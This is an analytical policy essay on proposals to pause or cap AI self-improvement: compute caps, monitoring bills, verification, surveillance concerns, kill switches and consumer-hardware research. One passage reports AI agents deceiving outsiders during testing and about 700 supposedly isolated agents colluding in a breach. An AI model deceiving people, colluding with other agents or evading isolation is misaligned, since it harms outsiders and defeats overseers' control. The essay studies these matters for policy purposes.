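Newsom's recommendations treat recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor without human input. Under that definition, at most the 12 units of agent-designed experiments count, and the lab is well under the cap. A broader definition might include all research in which AI does a substantial part of the work. The human-designed experiments and the training data would then count too, bringing the total to 35 units, and the lab would have to cut 15. If the state counted everything except answering customers, the total would be 55.

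Under the middle definition, the lab could also comply by relabelling work instead of stopping it. It could say that the 10 units of training data are for an existing product, and that 6 units of experiments are safety work because they make models more reliable. Its total would then fall from 35 to 19, just below the cap. These claims needn't be dishonest. Anthropic's April 2026 project, in which agents looked for ways that a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, used automated AI research for a safety purpose. If the emergency office also required a minimum amount of compute for reducing risks, relabelling an experiment as safety work would help the lab meet both the minimum and the cap.

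The limit also depends on which total the 20% applies to. If it applied only to the 55 units that don't serve customers, the limit would be 11 units, and the lab would exceed it even on the narrowest definition. If it applied to all compute, a company could raise its limit by growing. With another 50 units for customers, the lab would have 150 in total and could use 30 for self-improvement, even though its research would be no safer.

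The quarterly reviews could correct for this. If the lab's total compute doubled over a year, the office would have to lower the cap from 20% to about 17%, 14%, 12% and then 10% to keep the permitted amount at 20 units. But algorithmic progress would still let researchers do more with the same 20 units, and a lab that had to cut experiments would drop the least promising ones first. A discovery like the Transformer also needs so little compute that the cap might not stop it.

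A broad category would be easier to enforce. The state could cap all compute that a lab uses to train models or test changes to them, whatever the purpose, and set a higher percentage to allow for the wider scope. Evaluators could check this total largely from records of which jobs ran on which chips, without deciding why somebody ran them. But safety research would then compete with capabilities research for the same allowance, and Becker's supporters want companies to do more safety research. Exempting safety research would protect it but bring back the argument over how to label research. Evaluators inside the company could settle some of these disputes by reading the research plans.

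The bill's other limit, the wait before a lab can use a new model to help train others, looks simpler because evaluators would mostly need to know when the lab finished the model and when its researchers started using it. But evaluators would still have to decide what counts as new. Labs produce many intermediate versions during training, and a lab could treat each one as a small update to the last.

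### Measuring self-improvement without limiting it

Lawmakers could write these definitions better if they knew how much research AI already does. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill from the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan, is mainly an attempt to find out. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing centre, to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models, but it wouldn't forbid or delay anything.

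The bill applies to companies that have testing agreements with the government. Federal evaluators could ask these companies for their estimates of unreviewed AI work and how they made them. The methods matter because a company might report the share of its code that AI wrote, the number of experiments that agents ran, or the hours that staff saved, and these could give very different impressions of the same lab. Before a company deploys a model, the centre would also run its own tests of whether the model can do AI research autonomously.

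Those tests could miss the systems that matter most. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides points out that a lab's most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees, and a model that nobody plans to deploy might never undergo a pre-deployment test. The internal figures could fill part of this gap, but they would be the companies' own estimates, and the sponsors describe a power to request them without mentioning any penalty for refusing.

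The testing centre is also in a weak political position. Kornbluh reports that the administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and that President Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI. A bill that only provides for measurement may suit this administration better than one that sets limits. The bill's main value for a later pause would be the baseline figures that officials would need to show that self-improvement was accelerating.

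### Amodei's plan and Anthropic's delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to go further than measurement but opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation for the companies at the frontier. They would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block a training run that looked too risky. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

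A 90-day wait would delay progress by less than 90 days, because the company could keep using the older model in the meantime. Suppose research goes one and a half times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In 90 days with the old model, the company would do work that would take 60 days with the new one, so the wait would delay it by about 30 days. A wait of fixed length causes a longer delay when the jump between models is bigger, which is sensible because the largest jumps probably most need examining.

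Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.) He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. On the same assumption about speed, the wait would set it back about five days per model.

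*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that a six-week delay to Anthropic's large run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Part of the reason may be that rivals didn't stop, and that Anthropic's researchers could keep looking for better methods while the run waited. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of a process nobody has observed, but even if it were too low by a factor of five, the delay would be about two weeks. A law could do better by covering every leading company and by slowing the research as well as the final runs.

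Amodei's critics suspect that his rules would serve Anthropic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that his proposals had been poorly received outside the company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The usual worry about regulatory capture is that large firms can afford rules that ruin small ones, but this worry applies less to a rule that exempts small firms. The leading companies might still gain, for instance if the law locked in their current ranking or protected them from lawsuits. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed Amodei's and OpenAI's support for on-site inspectors but insisted that governments not give the companies a liability shield in return.

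There is better evidence for a different suspicion, that Anthropic wants a high bar for intervention. In October its confidential draft for Congress proposed blocking a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Such a test is hard to apply to self-improvement. An experiment that makes the next model a better researcher hurts nobody directly, so officials would have to predict what that model's successors might do several generations later. The mandatory wait in Amodei's November plan avoids this problem because it applies without anyone having to forecast a disaster.

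### Where the work might go

Critics could object that all of these rules, except the one that only measures, would move the work to somebody else. Researchers could leave a covered company for a smaller one. A covered lab could pay a contractor to run experiments on the contractor's chips. Plenty of hardware is available, since more than half of the world's AI compute is used outside the biggest developers. Amodei himself writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". Some of them are in other countries, and others publish open-weight models, which nobody can recall after they are downloaded.

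Careful drafting would deal with some of this. A law could count any experiment a company commissions toward that company's own compute, and it could cover every developer above a certain size instead of a fixed number. Becker's five fastest labs are a poor target because if a sixth lab overtook one of them, the rule would stop covering the overtaken lab, even though it would be no less dangerous than before.

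An American rule cannot cover a foreign rival, however it is drafted, and this limits how much time the approach can gain. Suppose the nearest uncovered developer is six months behind, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues estimated for the leading Chinese company, and keeps progressing at the leaders' former pace. If the leaders stop completely, it catches up in six months. If they continue at half speed, it takes twelve months, and at 80% of full speed it takes thirty. But in each case the world reaches the next dangerous capability at most six months later than it otherwise would have, because the uncovered developer will get there six months after the unrestricted leaders would have. If an uncovered American company were only two months behind, the rule would gain at most two months.

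Supporters reply that six months could be very valuable if the danger is as close as Christiano fears, especially if companies spend the time on safety. Rivals might also slow down when the leaders do, they add, since rivals learn from the leaders' papers and models. And a country that already inspects its own companies has something to offer in negotiations. Khanna's bill combines domestic rules with export controls and a search for agreements. Brakel wants governments to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, and at the same time to invest in hardware verification for a future deal between the United States and China.

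Brakel gives the strongest answer to displacement, but treats restrictions on the leading companies as a first stage. Hardware verification would have to cover chips that those companies don't own, or the work could move to those chips. Verification would probably begin with large data centres, where governments would learn little about private people from it. How far it had to extend to smaller clusters would depend on how small a cluster could do useful research.

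## The case against trying to enforce a pause

Critics of a pause think governments shouldn't start inspecting chips to enforce one. They make three arguments that people often conflate: inspectors couldn't verify a pause, a working pause would restrict liberty too much, and the people running it would abuse their power. The arguments can't simply be added together, since a ban that nobody can enforce, for example, won't lead to a police state. Nora Belrose, of the open-source AI group EleutherAI, addressed this in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) by calling her opposition "disjunctive". She doubted that governments could establish an effective global pause, and thought one would do more harm than good if they did.

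### Koonin's argument about verification

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, makes the verification argument most fully. In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), he accepts that advanced AI poses real risks and that governments can regulate its use within their borders, for instance in hiring or medical diagnosis. But he thinks they can't control its development worldwide. He says arms control has worked best where a weapons programme needs buildings that outsiders can observe and materials they can withhold. He argues that AI development needs neither, so inspectors couldn't tell a violator from an ordinary user. A government that expected a military advantage from cheating would then cheat, and the agreement would restrain only the countries that honoured it.

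Koonin thinks AI development is harder to detect than work on nuclear or biological weapons. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, and enrichment plants or reactors, so the International Atomic Energy Agency has buildings to visit and material to count, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya evaded inspectors for a time. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and a government might reveal its plans by vaccinating its own population before an attack. With AI, researchers have already published the main methods, people can copy a finished model in seconds, and a data centre training a language model looks from outside like one forecasting the weather. Koonin writes that "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice" for someone determined to start.

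Koonin is right that a building doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, but his claim that there is "no material to interdict" goes too far. Advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, and PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* cites export controls that already keep ASML's best machines from the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. SMIC still makes AI chips, but its process is about three years behind and has a high defect rate, so controls on suppliers can evidently slow a determined country without stopping it.

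Koonin's example of an undetectable project is training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text. If the developer used two trillion fragments, the total would be about 8×10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in about ten days. The cloud company would know who had rented a thousand chips, and a know-your-customer rule could require it to ask why. Such a rule wouldn't help if a government owned the data centre and wanted to hide the work.

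Chemical weapons are a closer comparison than nuclear ones. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit ordinary factories that use some of the same ingredients for peaceful products, so dual-use equipment doesn't make inspection pointless. Koonin notes that signatories have repeatedly violated the chemical and biological bans, but he still recommends the chemical one as a model for narrow agreements on AI, calling it "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing". He wouldn't extend the model to AI development as a whole, because a state loses little by renouncing nerve gas but would lose medical advances, economic growth and military power by renouncing better AI. Its doctors, farmers and software developers would also object.

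Koopman and Frazier (2026), in *Myopathy of Bernie & AOC's pausing data centers*, make a similar point about a bill to halt data-centre construction, which they say would amount to pausing AI. ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence but also opposes a domestic ban on building data centres, arguing in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that it wouldn't stop superintelligence.

Koonin expects governments to treat AI restraint as they have treated climate agreements, which they sign and then neglect once the costs appear. Governments that see advanced AI as a weapon have a reason to cheat, but they would have much less reason if they came to believe that a superintelligence would destroy the country that built it. Scher and colleagues' proposal depends on governments coming to believe this, and few have done so.

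Better technology might reduce the need for trust. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan's proponents describe its verification as "trustless", meaning that neither side could cheat. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each government would still have to trust the other's declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware, and that many of the systems don't exist yet.

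Friedman also notes that the plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute. The remaining 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would be 200,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month at full speed. But that many chips would draw roughly 220 megawatts, which is hard to hide in one place, and spreading them over many sites would slow training. According to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a secret project would struggle to stay undetected. That is plausible at today's scale, but much less so for a project that needs a hundredth as many chips.

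### The cost in liberty

Other critics worry more about a pause that governments could enforce. The Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars at Georgia Tech, shares this worry but also thinks a pause is unenforceable. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) says that a pause "just does not work", because governments would refuse to let others inspect their systems and nobody could compel the most powerful governments to do so. If it did work, "it would involve systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide". (ICT is information and communications technology, which includes ordinary computers and networks.) The group points to the US government's decades of effort to keep strong encryption from civilians, which protected its ability to spy on them.

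The argument depends on how quickly AI experiments come to need less hardware. Belrose expected computing performance per dollar to keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, and so expected a pause to become harder to enforce. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an experiment that needs 1,000 chips today would need about four after five years. If hardware also improved at the rate Belrose expected, one new chip at today's price would be enough. A law that covered only clusters of 1,000 chips would by then be useless. To keep it working, legislators would have to lower the limit repeatedly, until the law covered machines in private homes.

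To keep the ban in force at that point, the authorities would need to know who owned powerful graphics cards and what they ran on them. They might also have to inspect encrypted traffic, in case people were pooling their machines. Belrose thought that the global authority needed to enforce such a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she counted as an existential catastrophe in itself.

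David Manheim, who favoured regulation, answered that most treaties do some good without working perfectly, and that none so far has led to global tyranny. According to Astral Codex Ten, he cited the successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. But those bans didn't have to cover home computers, which become more useful for breaking a pause on AI self-improvement every year.

### Why supporters of a halt reach the opposite conclusion

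Scher and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They also expect home computers to become dangerous if research continues, and dislike the idea of monitoring them.

| Step | Critics of a pause | Supporters of an international halt |
|---|---|---|
| If research continues, small machines will eventually be enough for dangerous work | Yes | Yes |
| A ban would then require monitoring private computers | Yes | Yes |
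| Can governments hold back the research before then, at an acceptable cost? | No | Yes, if they start while the work still needs large clusters |
| Conclusion | Don't attempt a ban | Act early, and restrict the research as well as the chips |

Supporters and critics of an enforced pause disagree over whether governments can hold back research. Critics can point out that some research needs little hardware. The experiments behind the Transformer would have fallen well below the draft treaty's limit for training without oversight. A research ban would therefore have to rely on watching people, and it could fail in countries where people are afraid to report violations.

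Yet even an imperfectly enforced ban could delay the point at which one chip is enough. If hardware kept improving as before, halving the rate of algorithmic progress would move that point from five years away to about eight. Cutting the rate by nine-tenths would move it to about 18 years, and stopping algorithmic progress altogether would move it to 25. These figures assume that today's trends otherwise continue and that small machines get the full benefit. The draft treaty would also restrict research on better chips, which might add more years. A ban could therefore be worthwhile even if critics are right that enforcement would eventually extend to people's homes, provided that researchers used the delay to make advanced AI safe and governments then lifted the ban.

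Critics doubt that governments would lift a pause. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett cited the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as a temporary moratorium that became permanent. He feared that an AI pause might collapse or require increasingly harsh international pressure. That risk is especially serious for Scher and colleagues' plan, because it could last for decades.

Some supporters hope to avoid home monitoring by regulating factories. Scott Alexander defends Plan A this way in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, much as American makers and sellers of controlled medicines do. He thinks this would make chipmaking one of the most heavily regulated American industries but would barely affect anyone outside it. If production of consumer devices were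 on course to roughly double, governments might tax the devices or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that the chips couldn't train AI.

The comparison with medicines helps correct talk of an "Orwellian dystopia", and a tax is far less intrusive than a search. But factory rules wouldn't change the computers people already own. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model today would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many to gather in secret. If methods became three times as efficient each year, after five years one device in a few thousand would be enough to train a model as good as today's best. Plan A would also have companies publish their research, so the improved methods would be available to everyone.

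Alexander admits that Plan A would also restrict freedom by banning the training of new open-weight models after 2030. A pause that ended open releases would face well-funded opposition from many companies. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations called for wider adoption of open-weight models in a letter that more than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to Scott (2026). The letter doesn't address surveillance.

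### Regulatory capture

Even if inspectors could enforce a pause without entering anyone's home, the companies being regulated might shape the rules to their own advantage, which is known as regulatory capture. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks made this charge against Amodei's November plan, arguing that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A laboratory with one family of models can spread the cost of an audit over billions of dollars in revenue, but a business with a dozen small custom models can't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) raised the same concern about Sam Altman's proposal for an international body to certify AI companies, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that certification would require.

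Legislators could exempt small developers, but the exemption might not last. In October Sacks objected to a draft bill from Anthropic that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he expected it eventually to "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point about fixed thresholds. If the price of computation keeps falling by 30% a year, the rate Alexander cites, training a model that crosses the threshold would cost about a sixth as much after five years. Legislators would have to raise the threshold to keep start-ups exempt, but algorithmic progress makes a model of any given size more capable each year, which is a safety reason to lower it. A pause that kept working would therefore tend to cover more and more companies.

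Amodei replied to an earlier version of the charge in August, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies, and that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". That is a reasonable test, because a mandatory wait before using a new model in research would burden the leaders most, whereas a licence for every developer would hurt start-ups most.

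Sacks has interests too. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) describes him as an AI investor as well as a White House adviser. Companies can also capture policy by preventing rules. In a study of large AI companies' influence, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the narratives most often used to justify capture. Dave Karpf shares Sacks's distrust of Amodei but not his politics. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he asks whether the industry should police itself when Anthropic is winning the race, and he thinks regulation can change what companies have an incentive to build. If companies are likely to corrupt the rules, that is a reason to keep them from writing the rules, but it is a reason to have no pause only if nobody else could write them competently.

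### Nvidia and kill switches

Governments and criminals could also misuse enforcement tools. Plan A eventually calls for AI chips that either the United States or China could stop at any time. In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement against such remote controls, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company argued that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure, because anyone who discovered how to operate it could disable the chips. It called such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and noted that its processors are used in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar.

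Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip as a precedent. The US government introduced this encryption chip in 1993 and could get the keys to read users' messages. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and the government's access put users off. Nvidia objects to controls that owners can't remove, but not to optional software that owners control, such as a phone's remote-wipe function.

Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because foreign customers who feared that Washington could switch off their chips might buy from someone else. Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, and the company published its statement in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer, wrote the statement, according to MLex's *Nvidia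 defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

The security argument doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives, but it applies to some proposals more than others. Rules could limit the switch to data-centre chips, which would spare hospital scanners, and require that buyers be told about it. Somebody who stole the keys could still shut down much of a country's computing, and either government might use its switch in a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. A chip that only reported its location would carry less of this risk. Scher and colleagues' draft avoids most of it by relying on inspectors, who would need more access to buildings and data.

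### What the critics would do instead

The critics' alternatives mostly leave research alone and address harmful uses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market policy group, would allow experimentation unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use laws against specific abuses (R Street Institute, *The high price of regulating AI*). Sacks prefers product liability. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He also told them to stop asking for an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). From 9 December 2026, the European Union applies strict liability to standalone software, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence.

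Koonin has the fullest programme, and none of it requires governments to know who owns graphics cards. He would make American laboratories record their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and let a government body read the records in confidence. Governments would strengthen critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks and fund research into how models work. They would seek international agreements only on narrow dangers, such as AI-designed biological weapons or attacks on nuclear command systems. He also wants the United States to stay ahead, because he trusts its laboratories more than their likely replacements.

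Supporters of a pause reply that most of these measures take effect only once a dangerous system exists. ControlAI holds that the primary danger is the development of superintelligence itself. The incidents of 2026 partly support this reply. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes several cases in which AI agents harmed or tried to deceive outsiders during testing. METR found that in the Hugging Face breach, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. A law about products on sale wouldn't have covered the internal prototype involved, and California sued only after the breach.

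The records Koonin proposes could expose a problem earlier, and he would let officials demand changes before it became a crisis. Liability works less well against the worst cases, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after an extinction. Defences are useful against both ordinary hackers and escaped models, but they have to improve as fast as the attackers do.

All of these measures work better if AI improves gradually, so that the first serious failures are survivable and people can learn from them. Belrose expected gradual progress by default and thought a pause would endanger it. Chips would keep improving during the pause, becoming at least 16 times as fast after ten years, and developers would use all that improvement at once when the pause ended. But she was writing in 2023, when AI systems did little of the research on their successors. METR's estimate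 of the speed-up at Anthropic weakens the case for expecting gradual progress, though a doubling is still far from the sudden leap Belrose feared.

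## Can self-improvement research be done on consumer hardware?

A pause would not need to cover home computers if self-improvement requires a frontier lab, but the evidence so far is mixed. People have automated AI research on a single machine, though that research improved very small models or the software around a large model that somebody else trained.

### A tiny model on one graphics card

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published the best-known experiment of this kind, autoresearch, in 2026. An AI agent receives about 630 lines of code that train a small language model. It edits the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks the score. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen before, so lower is better. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version. This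 allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred overnight. A person still writes the research strategy, in a separate file of instructions. According to the website VibeCodeHQ, the score doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary size, so the agent can change the vocabulary and still compare results.

In one session on a single card, the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. At twelve experiments an hour, that takes about seven hours. Renting an A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, for that long would cost about $9 at the $1.25 an hour that Cruz gives in *Orion-100B*. This excludes the fees for the agent's own language model, which would normally run in a data centre.

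Most of the changes reported in *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* (Garry's List) are adjustments to settings. The agent halved the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) and lengthened the final phase of training, when learning slows down. It also raised two learning rates and added a ninth layer. These changes are useful, but a competent engineer would try them too. Some of the smaller gains may also be luck, since the agent judged 83 attempts by the same score and kept whatever improved it.

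It is hard to say how much of this would help a large model. The model in that session started with eight layers, each 512 numbers wide, or roughly 25 million parameters plus its vocabulary tables. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, has about 100,000 times as many. The five-minute limit also favours changes that produce gains quickly. A smaller batch lets the model make more updates in five minutes, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes that batch size grows with the amount of training data, so a lab that trains for months would probably want a larger one. Karpathy also ran the agent on eight H100s, where it kept 29 of 276 changes, and for two days on a 12-layer model, where it found about 20. Even if all of those also helped a model several times larger, nobody would know whether they help frontier models until a frontier lab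 tried them.

The 83 experiments would total about 2.5×10¹⁹ FLOP on an H100 running at full speed, about 1/400 of what Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let anyone use without permission. The treaty's ban on research into better training methods would arguably cover the experiments, but its limits on chips and training runs would not.

### The software around a rented model

Ordinary software turns a language model into an agent by giving it tools, feeding it files and determining what happens after an error. Somebody who can't afford to train a better model can still improve this software. In the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent does this by rewriting its own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself once it had proved that the change was an improvement. Nobody managed to build a practical one. The newer system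 tests its changes instead of proving them. It keeps an archive of agents, selects some as parents, and has each parent modify its own code to produce a new agent. A new agent can join the archive even if it isn't the best so far, because its descendants may improve on it.

The search procedure stays fixed in that system, but other systems have gone further. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive a whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure that produces the edits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in more than one domain.

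Rewriting an agent's software doesn't change the underlying model, so the owner needs little more than an ordinary computer and an account with an AI company. The improvements can carry over if the owner connects the software to a larger model, although a stronger model may no longer need the workarounds. But rewriting the software mostly brings out abilities that the model already has. The agent may become a better programmer without producing a more capable successor, and a pause is mainly meant to prevent such successors. Most of the computing takes place in the AI company's data centre, so a know-your-customer rule could cover it.

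Companies have used related methods to improve large models. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve found changes that cut the training time of a large language model by 1%. Saving 1% on a frontier training run is worth a lot of money, but only to those who train such models. Many small companies could have afforded Anthropic's April 2026 project, but its result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

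### Gains that appear only at scale

Results from small models may be hard to carry over to large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* identifies the two changes that help more at larger scale as the Transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a model's size and its training data. Developers who kept scaling up with the frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while for developers of small models, algorithms improved at a rate closer to that of hardware.

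A private researcher therefore benefits less from known methods and also has more trouble finding new ones. Someone with a few good graphics cards could repeat the experiments behind the Transformer today, but the design's advantage over its predecessors was smaller at that scale than it is in current models. A person who tests hundreds of ideas on one card will see many small gains and have little way to tell which would grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress for this reason. If so, a cap on large experiments would help a pause more than critics expect, because it would also delay the improvements that make small machines more capable.

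*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about small budgets. In its model, cheap AI systems eventually catch up with the frontier, even if some gains grow with scale. This could happen much more slowly if the leading companies keep their methods and data secret, but it continues as long as the field shares some progress. Publishing research, as Plan A would require, would speed it up.

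### Replacing compute with more researchers

How much a hundred tireless AI researchers could achieve with only one graphics card would depend on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

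Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for research effort F:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If the weights are equal and there is one unit of each input, research effort is also one unit. Increasing labour a hundredfold with compute fixed raises effort about thirtyfold if σ is 2, but not quite twofold if σ is 0.5. With σ at 0.5, effort would stay below two units however much labour was added.

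Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the first version of their model, which uses total research compute, the elasticity is 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes. The second version uses the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it takes to train a frontier model, and gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

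The estimates disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay. Labs bought so much more compute that wages made up a smaller share of their costs, which is what happens when firms can substitute a cheaper input for a more expensive one. But labs also spent a growing share on experiments even as each became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

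The second version seems closer to how the work is done, because some gains hardly show in small experiments, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had the ratio of research compute to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed that the same ratio of one to three held for every lab in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, which is the quantity the second version is supposed to study. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The ratio also fits poorly with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, though the two analyses may divide up spending differently.

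If labour and compute are complements, AI systems that improve their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips won't be able to run enough experiments, and progress will slow. Progress could still accelerate if each discovery made the next one easier to find, but Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If labour and compute are substitutes, rapid self-improvement without new hardware is at least possible, and controls on chips would do less to stop it.

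AI could also loosen the limit by getting more out of small experiments. If a lab can predict a frontier result from a test that uses a thousandth of the compute, it can run a thousand such tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu assume in their estimate that this ability stays constant. An AI system much better than people at making such predictions would help both frontier labs and the owner of a single card.

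Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that compute for experiments could hold back progress, but leaves this out of its model. The model does allow for duplicated effort, so doubling the number of researchers working in parallel less than doubles the rate of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labour and the compute for experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks. Inference is a problem for home research because AI researchers need chips to run. A person with one card can't run a hundred AI researchers without renting more chips, and the card can't be used for experiments while it is running an agent.

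### The models a home computer can run

An individual who doesn't want to rent a model can run a weaker one on their own computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run open-weight models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, a model with 32 billion parameters from the Korean company LG scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75% for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024.

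This is still Epoch AI's most recent figure for consumer hardware. If the lag has stayed the same and applies to research skills, home computers would be able to run agents like those in Anthropic's April project between October 2026 and April 2027. The real lag is probably longer because, as Epoch AI warns, developers more often tune small models to particular benchmarks. A model that does well on science questions may also lose track of a multi-day research project.

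Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released, so the lag behind their internal systems could be greater. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI put the average at four months in May, but its *Open-weight models* lists 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity as of October.

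Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but hardly anyone can run it at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes in their usual form and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese technology site IT Home. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 44 of them just to hold the compressed version. Even 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, have slightly too little memory to hold it.

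The model uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text, which keeps the arithmetic manageable. But different fragments need different parameters, so all of them have to be in fast memory. An owner could keep most of them on a disk and load them as needed, but the model would then be far too slow for hundreds of experiments. So in practice, a private person who wants a research agent of this quality will rent one.

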